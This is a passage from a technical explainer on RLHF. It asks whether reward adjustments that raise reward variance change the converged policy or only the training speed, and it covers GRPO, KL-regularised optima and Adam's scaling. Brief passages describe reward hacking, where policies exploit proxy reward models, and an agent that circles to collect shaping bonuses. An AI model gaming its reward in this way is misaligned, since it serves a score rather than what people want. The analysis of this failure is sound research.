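# Do reward adjustments that raise reward variance change the policy RLHF converges to, or only its speed?

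## What RLHF optimises, and what it means to change the result

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals such as helpfulness or a good tone, which nobody can write down as a rule but people recognise when they compare two answers. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022, and it has since become a standard stage in training chat models.

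RLHF can be slow when the answers a model is likely to give all receive nearly the same score, so some researchers have proposed spreading the scores out. This might only shorten training, or it might also change the model that training produces.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Given a prompt x (the text a user sends), a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y (the text it could return). It computes this probability from the probabilities of successive tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This distribution over responses is called the policy, written π(y|x), and the model answers by sampling from it.

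Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual recipe in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. They then collect comparisons, in which people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. In the last step, the fine-tuned model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third. The model at the start of the third step is called the reference policy, π_ref.

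Reward models usually follow the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a person prefers response a to response b is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), where r is the reward. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding the same constant to both does not change the probability. A gap of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance that a person prefers the response with the higher reward, and a gap of 0.7 to about 67%. Under this interpretation, widening the gaps overstates how strongly people prefer one response to another.

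To adjust the policy, most RLHF algorithms use a policy gradient. The algorithm samples a response y and finds the direction in which the model's parameters θ would have to move to make y more likely, which is ∇ log π(y|x). It then takes a step in that direction, multiplied by a number that measures how good the response was:

Δθ ∝ (how good y was) · ∇ log π(y|x)

A positive number makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. When the number is the reward, the average step points in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. This follows from the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π, which turns the gradient of an average over responses into an average that the algorithm can estimate by sampling.

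### The objective and its optimum

A reward model is only an imitation of human judgement. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, distinguish the proxy reward, which the algorithm uses in training, from the ground-truth reward, which stands for what people actually want. A policy that pursues the proxy too far can end up with responses that score well and serve nobody. RLHF therefore usually includes a cost for moving away from the reference policy, the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability on responses that π_ref considered unlikely. For each prompt, the objective is

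J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E denotes the average over responses sampled from π and β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. (Razin and colleagues write λ for β.) Training maximises the average of J over the prompts.

For β above zero the best policy has an exact formula, and a few lines suffice to find it. Fix a prompt and leave x out of the notation. Written as a single sum, the objective is

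J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that it adds up to some number Z and not to 1. Dividing it by Z gives a proper distribution, π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and the objective becomes

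J(π) = −β · KL(π‖π_opt) + β log Z

Only the first term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so π_opt, the KL-regularised optimum, is the unique maximiser. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and gets uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective.

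The formula is easiest to read as odds. For any two responses a and b,

π_opt(a)/π_opt(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Under the optimal policy, the odds between two responses are the reference policy's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward gap and β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats this as a generalised Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence. A response with zero probability under the reference policy therefore stays at zero, however high its reward.

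When β is zero, there is no KL penalty, and any policy that puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses is optimal. This unregularised optimum depends only on which responses have the highest reward, not on the size of the reward gaps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β shrinks towards zero, the KL-regularised optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy supports. If several of these responses tie, the limit divides the probability among them in proportion to their probabilities under π_ref, whereas at β = 0 any division is optimal. Both cases matter in practice, and Lambert reports that many codebases for training reasoning models now switch the KL penalty off.

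Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, with rewards 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one quarter. The optima are as follows.

| Reward | Reference policy | Optimum, β = 0.25 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.639 | 0.935 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.193 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.129 | 0.017 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0 |

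At β = 0.25, the penalty cancels almost all the gain from always giving the best response. A policy that does so earns a reward of 0.9, but subtracting the penalty of 0.347 leaves 0.553, barely above the reference policy's 0.55. The optimum in the third column scores 0.665.

### Reward variance

How far apart are the rewards in this example? Razin and colleagues measure the separation by the reward variance, which belongs to one prompt and one policy:

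Var(r) = E[(r(x,y) − E[r(x,y)])²]

with both averages over responses sampled from the policy. In the example the mean reward is 0.55, the deviations from it are 0.35, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.35, and the average of their squares is 0.0625. An equivalent definition is half the average squared gap between the rewards of two responses sampled independently.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the rewards. If the four rewards stay the same but the policy follows the β = 0.25 column of the table, the variance falls to about 0.038, because the policy now gives the best response most of the time. Even a reward model that separates good responses from bad ones very sharply can produce almost no variance if the policy hardly ever gives the responses that the model separates. Reward variance is also different from the variance that reinforcement learning researchers usually want to reduce,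 which is the noise in a gradient estimated from a limited number of samples. By contrast, training needs reward variance. Razin and colleagues proved that when it is low for the initial policy, the objective is nearly flat there and policy-gradient training is slow.

Reward variance and the KL-regularised optimum both depend on the gaps between rewards, so there is reason to suspect that an adjustment meant to change the variance will also change the optimum.

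### The advantage in GRPO

The number that multiplies a response's update need not be the raw reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. Each response gets an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all rewards in the group are equal, the formula reads 0/0 and the advantage counts as zero. A group made up of the four responses above has a standard deviation of 0.25, so their advantages are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Every token of a response receives that response's advantage. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 responses per question and set β to 0.04, with the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss and not as a deduction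 from the reward.

### Three meanings of "where training ends"

π_opt is the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. It depends on the rewards, β and π_ref but not on the training process, so training does not necessarily reach it.

An algorithm may converge to a policy other than π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z. A policy is stationary for an algorithm if the algorithm, on average, no longer changes it. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) makes this definition exact for GRPO. In each round, GRPO samples from the current policy and looks for a new policy that maximises a training objective built from those samples. A policy is stationary if it maximises the objective built from its own samples. Ignoring a clipping rule that limits the size of each update, the paper shows that GRPO's stationary policies generally differ from the policy given by the formula above.

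Small choices in the code can cause such a discrepancy, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows. The obvious way to estimate the KL penalty from a sampled response y is to compute log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), whose average over samples from π is exactly the KL divergence. If a programmer puts this estimate straight into the loss and lets the software differentiate it, the result is ∇ log π(y), because the reference policy does not depend on θ. This gradient averages to zero over samples from π, so the penalty has no effect on the average update, whatever the value of β. The algorithm then follows, on average, the gradient of the reward alone, even though the stated objective has a KL-regularised optimum. GRPO commonly uses a different estimate, which does affect the average update, but the paper shows that its gradient is also biased and so does not optimise the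 intended objective.

The model that people actually use is the checkpoint (the saved copy of the policy) at which developers stop training. They may stop after a fixed number of steps, at a set distance from the reference policy, or when an evaluation stops improving. They often have good reason to stop before convergence. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while response quality peaks and then declines.

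The choice of checkpoint can have much the same effect as the KL penalty. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against a proxy reward model and scored them with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for the ground truth. When they varied the strength of the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly concludes that stopping at a KL threshold is an implicit form of KL regularisation.

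Two training procedures with the same theoretical optimum can produce different models. Suppose developers train to the KL-regularised optimum, make the result the new reference policy, and train again with the same rewards. After k rounds the formula gives π_ref(y)·exp(k·r(y)/β), normalised, which is also the optimum of a single round with penalty strength β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two procedures in experiments. They matched on the proxy reward, as the formula predicts, but repeatedly resetting the reference policy led to a significantly higher true reward. Their shared optimum cannot explain that difference, so the path that training took evidently mattered.

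A reward adjustment that changes only the speed of training can still change the model developers end up with. Suppose an adjustment doubles the pace but leaves both the maximiser and the stationary policy unchanged. Developers who stop after 1,000 steps will get a different model, because the policy will have moved further. If they stop at a fixed distance from the reference policy instead, most of the difference may disappear, though two runs can move the same distance in different directions.

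Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, propose GRPOVI, a method that aims to speed up training by spreading out the rewards in each group of responses. The adjustment uses the probabilities that the policy assigns to the responses, and it preserves the rewards' probability-weighted mean and ranking. Does preserving the ranking leave the policy that maximises the objective unchanged when there is a KL penalty, or only when there is none? Does GRPO, which rescales every group of rewards anyway, still converge to the same policy? If either policy changes, how much of the change is present in the checkpoint at which developers stop training?

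## Flattening an accurate reward: how variance sets the speed

Why low reward variance slows training is easiest to see in a policy that has one adjustable number θ(y) for every response y and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(z)). Theorists call this a tabular policy. Without a KL penalty, the gradient of the expected reward V with respect to θ(y) is

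π(y) · (r(y) − V)

so a response moves the policy only if it is fairly likely and its reward differs from the average. The squared length of the whole gradient is Σ π(y)² (r(y) − V)². Because π(y)² never exceeds π(y), this is at most Σ π(y) (r(y) − V)², which is the reward variance. The gradient can therefore be no longer than the standard deviation of the reward.

In the earlier example, four equally likely responses have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The standard deviation is 0.25 and the gradient has length 0.125. Moving the rewards ten times closer to their mean gives 0.585, 0.555, 0.545 and 0.515. The ranking stays the same, but the variance falls from 0.0625 to 0.000625 and the gradient shrinks to 0.0125. A KL penalty doesn't change the first step, because training starts at the reference policy, where the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

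In a real language model, all responses share the same parameters, so the bound takes a different form. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the size of the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the length of the responses and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The bound applies however bad the responses are, so a model that nearly always gives equally poor answers gets almost no signal to change them. Adam, the standard optimiser, does not solve this problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so low-variance prompts still contribute just as little relative to the others.

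In experiments with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base, three of seven text-generation datasets contained many prompts with poor rewards and almost no reward variance. Higher learning rates, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for randomness did not adequately fix this. A little supervised fine-tuning worked better. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

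### A lower bound on training time

A small gradient at the start does not by itself imply slow training, since the gradient could grow quickly once the policy begins to move. Razin and colleagues ruled this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too when the variance is low. Let t be the time that training needs to raise the expected reward on some prompt by a fixed amount g. They proved that

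t ≥ C · (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average runs over the training prompts and the variance is that of the initial policy. C depends on g, β, the maximum response length and the network's sensitivity to its parameters during training. The result assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It holds with or without a KL penalty, and g can be a gain in the proxy reward or in the ground-truth reward.

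The minimum time scales with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a 1,000-fold fall in variance raises it only tenfold. For tabular policies the exponent is −1/2 instead of −1/3, and the same fall raises the minimum time about 32-fold.

The theorem gives a lower bound on training time but no upper bound. Raising the variance reduces the lower bound, so training could be faster, but it may also take the same time or even longer. Yang and colleagues cite this theorem when they conclude that GRPOVI trains faster because it raises the variance, but that conclusion would need an upper bound.

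### When a fast reward is guaranteed

Razin and colleagues did prove an upper bound, for tabular policies and a special kind of reward. Pick a response y⁺ whose ground-truth reward exceeds the initial average by more than g. Give it the maximum reward of 1, and give every other response a reward between 0 and the initial probability of y⁺. If β is small enough, the ground-truth reward rises by g within

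t ≤ 4n/(1 − ρ)⁴ · (1/π_ref(y⁺) − 1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training prompts, and ρ is the probability of y⁺ that would ensure the gain even if every other response had the lowest possible reward. The limit is roughly proportional to 1/π_ref(y⁺), so the guarantee is useful only if the initial policy sometimes produces y⁺.

The theorem requires a very small β. If y⁺ has a probability of 1%, ρ is 0.75 and the least likely response has a probability of 0.001, β must be below about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. The authors used 0.05 in their experiments.

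This fast reward can also lead to a different policy. It may rank almost every pair of responses wrongly, as long as y⁺ comes first. If y⁺ is not the best response according to the ground truth, the unregularised optimum under the fast reward is the wrong response. Razin and colleagues contrast this with a reward that ranks every pair correctly but keeps all the values within a narrow range, which preserves the unregularised optimum but can make training take arbitrarily long.

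No reward trains every initial policy quickly. If two rewards each single out a different good response, each reward trains a policy quickly when the policy already produces that response with reasonable probability, and slowly when it hardly ever does.

### The experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on 8,284 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, served as the ground truth. They trained five proxy reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training comparisons came from the initial policy's responses.

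They also made a sixth reward by flattening the ground truth. They multiplied ArmoRM's rewards by 0.001 for half of the prompts and left the rest unchanged, so the ranking of responses to each prompt was still perfect.

The algorithm was RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. With two responses sampled per prompt, the weight on each update is the difference between the two rewards.

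To compare rewards with different units, they divided each by its standard deviation over 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts. This sets the total variance to 1, so the reward variance is the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which cannot help the model choose between responses. Reward variance was 0.111 for the flattened reward, 0.256 for the ground truth and between 0.314 and 0.630 for the trained reward models.

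Training on the flattened reward raised the ground-truth score significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies raised that score more than training on the ground truth did. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.834 with the gain in ground-truth reward. Accuracy on the initial policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.283 with the ground-truth gain. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the ground-truth gain, with a correlation of 0.940.

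Each of these correlations rests on only six rewards, and the additional experiments show which of them are robust.

| Setting | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and ground-truth gain | Variance plus accuracy, and ground-truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, main experiment | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.286 |
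| Pythia-1B, another ground-truth model | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, another normalisation | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.808 |

Reward variance correlates strongly with the proxy gain almost everywhere, partly because a reward with a larger spread between responses has more room to rise in its own units. The ground-truth gain is the fairer test because it uses one scale for all the rewards. Its correlation with variance drops to between 0.26 and 0.41 outside the main experiment. In the third row, the trained reward models all had similar variances, so there was little variation to correlate with the gain.

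A simple reading of the theorem doesn't explain the last row. In that experiment, the researchers divided each reward by the square root of its average variance over the training prompts, so all six rewards had the same average variance and the theorem's minimum time no longer distinguished between them. Yet the share of variance measured earlier still predicted the proxy gain, at 0.936. Something other than the average must also matter, perhaps how the variance is distributed over the prompts. For the flattened reward, nearly all the variance comes from the half of the prompts that the researchers did not flatten.

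Experiments with publicly available reward models show that higher variance does not always come with higher accuracy. For Pythia-1B, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance of four reward models, 0.549, but was the least accurate on the policy's own responses. It produced the largest proxy gain, 0.474, and the smallest ground-truth gain, 0.108. The reward model with the lowest variance, 0.405, produced the largest ground-truth gain, 0.176.

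The best reward model also changed from one language model to another, as the theory predicts. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on the policy in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models. Performance after RLHF could drop significantly when the reward model and the policy descended from different base models, even if the reward model scored high on the benchmark.

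### What a few epochs can show about the optimum

The runs lasted six epochs, which is only three passes over the prompts under the training software's definition of an epoch. Runs this short can show which reward produces larger gains in a given number of steps, but not which policy training would eventually reach.

When training used the proxy reward models, the ground-truth score rose quickly but levelled off sooner than when training used the ground-truth reward, and in some cases it later declined. This pattern, known as reward hacking, shows that the proxies were steering training toward a different policy. However, the proxies also ranked responses differently from the ground truth, so their optima would have differed whatever their variance.

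At the same ground-truth score, the policy trained on a perfectly accurate reward was also significantly closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. Which reward works better can therefore depend on when training stops. Developers who stop after a small, fixed number of steps may prefer a high-variance proxy, while those who stop at a fixed distance from the reference policy will usually do better with an accurate reward.

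Only the ground truth and its flattened version had the same ranking, so only this pair isolates the effect of variance. But because both runs used β = 0.05, flattening changed the KL-regularised optimum as well as the speed of training. On the prompts with unchanged rewards, a one-unit reward gap between two responses multiplies their odds under the reference policy by exp(1/0.05), or about 485 million, in the KL-regularised optimum. On the flattened prompts, the same gap shrinks to 0.001 and multiplies the odds by only 1.02. The KL-regularised optimum for those prompts is therefore almost exactly the reference policy, although the unregularised optimum has not changed.

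Slow training and a different target would both leave the policy almost unchanged on the flattened prompts. At the very start of training, the small gradient must be the cause, because the KL penalty's gradient is zero there. Razin and colleagues also report that changing β had no noticeable effect on the trends, which suggests that slow training was the main cause in these short runs. A long run with β set to zero would distinguish the two explanations, because the policy would then keep moving towards the best response. Multiplying β by 0.001 on the flattened prompts would also distinguish them, because it would restore the original KL-regularised optimum and leave only the slowdown.

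### Higher variance with slower training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same authors, proved that a reward with higher initial variance can lead to slower training. In the paper's simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the bad ones −1. If the initial policy gives the best response with a probability of 1%, the mediocre one with 92% and a single bad one with 7%, the expected reward is 0.676 and the variance is 0.212. Lowering the mediocre response's reward to −1 reduces the variance to 0.040.

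Training stalls under the first reward, even though its higher variance alone would suggest faster training than under the second. Under the first reward, the gradient formula for tabular policies raises the mediocre response's parameter at a rate of 0.92 × (0.8 − 0.676) ≈ 0.114, but the best response's at only 0.01 × (1 − 0.676) ≈ 0.003, so the best response loses probability at first. As the policy settles on the mediocre response, the reward variance collapses, which stalls training. Under the second reward, only the best response has an above-average reward, and its probability grows from the start.

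Shang and colleagues proved that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough. If p is the initial probability of that response, then as p shrinks, training time grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) under the first reward and at most as fast as p^(−1) under the second. The reward variance under the initial policy does not predict the later collapse.

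This faster reward has the same unregularised optimum as the slower one because both rank the same response highest. With a KL penalty, their optima are very different. At β = 0.25, the optimum under the first reward makes the mediocre response about 41 times as likely as the best one, while the optimum under the second makes the best response about 32 times as likely as the mediocre one.

Without a penalty, the rewards have the same optimum, but training on the first reward may still never reach the best response. This can happen when responses share parameters so that making the mediocre one more likely makes the best one less likely.

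The researchers saw something similar in a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two formatting constraints, and compared partial credit (0.5 for each satisfied constraint) with an all-or-nothing reward (1 for satisfying both, 0 otherwise). When one constraint was much easier for the initial model, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but both with the all-or-nothing reward. In some cases with a large initial difference in difficulty, however, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

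### Which variance is useful

High reward variance can also be mostly noise. In *p1* (2026), the policy writes system prompts, the instructions a language model receives before a user's question, and is rewarded for how well the model then answers. The measured variance comes partly from real differences between system prompts and partly from chance differences between answers sampled under the same prompt. The policy can learn which system prompt is better only from the first part, and on ten problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the training gain rose linearly with that part.

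Low variance may mean that a reward model cannot distinguish between the responses. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem in image generation, where common reward models give almost identical scores to images from the same prompt. Dividing by the scores' tiny standard deviation magnifies the differences between them, including spurious ones, and the score then keeps rising while the images get worse.

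Part of Malik and colleagues' benchmark addresses a related concern, using questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model scores well on these if the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This spread also raises the variance, but it pushes the policy towards one of the right answers for no good reason.

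Prompt selection can raise the variance without changing the rewards. In *MMR1*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models that reason about images and text, and filled part of each batch with prompts that the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes didn't. If P is the share of correct answers, the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is P(1 − P), which is largest when P is one half. They also favoured prompts that produced varied reasoning, and drew the rest of the batch at random. They report better convergence and benchmark results.

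They also proved that the expected gain from one small training step is at least proportional to the reward variance, a kind of guarantee that Razin and colleagues' general theorem lacks. However, the proof assumes that the squared gradient is at least some constant c times the variance. For a tabular policy, the largest c that works for every reward can be as small as the probability of the least likely response, which is close to zero in a language model.

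Choosing prompts this way does not change the reward or the KL-regularised optimum for any prompt. It can still affect the final model when the network shares parameters across prompts, because prompts that appear more often have more weight in training when the network cannot fit them all.

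## Shifting, scaling and shaping rewards: what leaves the optimum alone

Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the KL-regularised optimum, because only the differences between those rewards affect it. If β is fixed and the reference policy gives every response some probability, the only reward changes that preserve the optimum are those that add the same amount to every response to a given prompt.

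### Which rewards share an optimum

Adding a shift f(x) that depends only on the prompt, so that r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x), doesn't change the optimal policy. In the formula for the optimum, the shift multiplies π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) by exp(f(x)/β) for every response. It also multiplies the normalising sum Z(x) by the same factor, so the two cancel.

For the other direction, take the logarithm of the formula and solve it for the reward:

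r(x,y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

If r and r′ have the same optimum, the first term on the right is the same for both. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

r′(x,y) − r(x,y) = β log Z′(x) − β log Z(x)

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so the two rewards differ by a prompt-only shift.

Both halves of the proof come from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The method relies on the second half, that the optimal policy determines the reward up to a shift, to fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The same shifts don't change the preference probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model, so the comparisons contain exactly the information about the reward that the optimum depends on.

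The condition on the reference policy matters because the reward of a response with zero probability under π_ref could change without affecting the optimal policy. Language models normally meet it because softmax gives every token a positive probability.

A prompt-only shift also leaves reward variance unchanged under every policy, because it adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt. An adjustment that raises the variance under even one policy is therefore not a prompt-only shift, and at a fixed β it must change the KL-regularised optimum, even if it preserves the ranking of the responses and their mean reward.

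How much the optimum changes depends on β. If d(y) = r′(y) − r(y) is the adjustment for one prompt, the new optimum is the old one multiplied by exp(d(y)/β) and normalised. With β at 0.04, the value in DeepSeekMath, an adjustment that widens the reward gap between two responses by 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by exp(2.5), about 12.

An adjustment can preserve the ranking of rewards and still change the optimum, as squaring shows. In the earlier example, four equally likely responses have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Squaring gives 0.81, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.04, which raises the variance from 0.0625 to 0.079. At β = 0.25, the optimal probability of the best response rises from 0.639 to 0.759. The new optimum scores 0.657 under the original objective, compared with 0.665 for the old one.

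Two reward functions can have the same variance under every policy but different optimal policies. For example, reversing the sign of every reward leaves the variance unchanged, but the optimal policy then favours the worst response.

A prompt-only shift f(x) does not change the optimum or the reward variance, but it can still make training faster. It adds f(x)·∇ log π(y|x) to the update. This term averages to zero over responses sampled from the policy, but a well-chosen shift reduces the noise in a gradient estimated from a few samples. *Direct Preference Optimization* explains that subtracting the term β log Z(x) from the reward does not change the optimum, while leaving it in can make the gradient noisy and training unstable. Subtracting a group's mean reward has a similar purpose.

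### Scaling the reward and the penalty together

If β can change too, one way to raise the variance and keep the optimum is to multiply both r and β by the same number a > 1. The optimum stays the same because its formula contains the reward only in the ratio r/β. As Razin and colleagues note, multiplying the rewards by a multiplies their variance by a².

No other kind of change preserves the optimum. By the argument above, a reward r′ with penalty strength β′ has the same optimum as r with β only if r′/β′ and r/β differ by a prompt-only shift, so r′ must be r multiplied by β′/β, plus a prompt-only shift. Squaring the reward does not have this form. In the example, it widens the gap between the best two responses from 0.3 to 0.45 but narrows the gap between the worst two from 0.3 to 0.21. Restoring the original odds would take a larger β for the best two and a smaller β for the worst two,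 so no single β restores both.

Joint scaling multiplies the whole objective, and therefore its gradient, by a. In plain gradient ascent, this is the same as multiplying the learning rate by a. Training follows the same path a times as fast if the steps are small enough, but it can overshoot if they are not. In the experiments with GPT-2 and T5-base, raising the learning rate did not adequately solve the problem of low-variance prompts.

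With Adam, even the change of learning rate mostly disappears. As Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, explain, the optimiser keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, corrects both for having started at zero, and takes a step of

learning rate · m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant, by default 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all gradients by a multiplies both m and √v by a. If ε is negligible, the factors cancel and Adam takes exactly the same steps as before. The reward variance has risen by a factor of a², and training is no faster.

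The cancellation can fail in three ways. One is that ε matters when gradients are very small, because multiplying the gradients by a has the same effect as dividing ε by a. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) gives the step for a constant gradient g as the learning rate times g/(|g| + ε). If g is 10⁻⁹ and ε is 10⁻⁸, the step is 9% of its full size. Multiplying both the reward and β by 100 raises the step to 91%, so joint scaling can help when gradients are small compared with ε.

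Gradient clipping can also change the path of training. It shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, so it affects larger gradients more often, and according to the same paper, it generally scales the gradient by a different factor at each step.

Finally, the factor may take effect partway through a run. *CreditFilter* (2026) gives a formula for this case, assuming a constant gradient. With Adam's default settings and a long run beforehand, a tenfold increase makes the steps larger, with a peak of about 5.2 times their previous size after about 17 steps. After 1,000 steps they are only 1.25 times as large, because the average of the squared gradients has mostly adjusted to the larger gradients.

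Scaling the reward without β is a different matter, since it amounts to dividing β by a and therefore changes the optimum.

### Changing the gaps when there is no penalty

When β is zero, the optimum depends only on which responses have the highest reward. A strict order-preserving adjustment keeps the same responses at the top, so it can raise the variance by any amount without changing the unregularised optimum. Squaring non-negative rewards, for example, leaves this optimum unchanged. If an adjustment creates ties, the original best response is still optimal but may no longer be the only one. Capping the example's rewards at 0.6, for instance, gives the best and second-best responses the same reward.

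This argument treats each prompt separately and assumes that a response always receives the same reward. It can fail if either assumption is false.

A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it may be unable to give the best response to all of them. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) notes that theorists often assume the policy class contains the optimal policy, but that this assumption often does not hold. Suppose a small network can answer in style A or style B but must use the same style for two equally frequent prompts.

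| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on prompt 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Reward on prompt 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average after squaring | 0.360 | 0.505 |

After squaring, B is still better on the first prompt and A is still better on the second, so a network that could tell the prompts apart would learn the same behaviour with either reward. But the restricted network should choose A under the original rewards and B under the squared ones.

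Scaling one prompt's rewards can have the same effect. Doubling the rewards on prompt 1 changes the averages to 0.90 for A and 1.05 for B, so B becomes the better choice. With a KL penalty, scaling the penalty on prompt 1 by the same factor would preserve the optimum for that prompt alone, but the prompt would still have twice the weight in training. A shift that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimum unchanged even for a restricted network, because it adds the same amount to the objective under every policy. Scaling the rewards and the KL penalty together, by one factor for all prompts, also leaves the optimum unchanged.

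Adam does not generally correct a change in the relative weights of prompts, for the same reason that it does not help low-variance prompts. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows this for forecasting models that learn from three data sources with different scales. Adam removed the risk, present with plain gradient descent, that large gradients would make training diverge. But the same source dominated training with both optimizers, and the ratio of the sources' gradients at the start was identical.

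The second assumption fails when rewards are random. Suppose response A always scores 0.6, while response B scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. B's average is 0.5, so A is the better response. After squaring, A scores 0.36 and B still averages 0.5, so the optimum switches to B. Squaring kept the individual scores in the same order but changed the order of their averages, which the objective depends on.

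Rewards are random when an AI judge gives the same response different scores on different occasions, or when a policy learns to write system prompts, as in *p1*. Averaging many scores for each response before adjusting them avoids most of the problem. A right-or-wrong reward avoids it entirely, because any order-preserving change to the values 0 and 1 only scales and shifts them, which also preserves the order of averages.

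### Rewards for parts of a response

So far each response has received a single reward. Developers could also reward individual tokens or sentences, so that the policy learns which parts of a response were good. Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and it can easily change what the policy learns.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The slides give a simpler version in which every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A move forward and a move back give a total reward of 1, so the agent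 gets more reward by repeating them indefinitely than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. It starts from a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state the agent can be in. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

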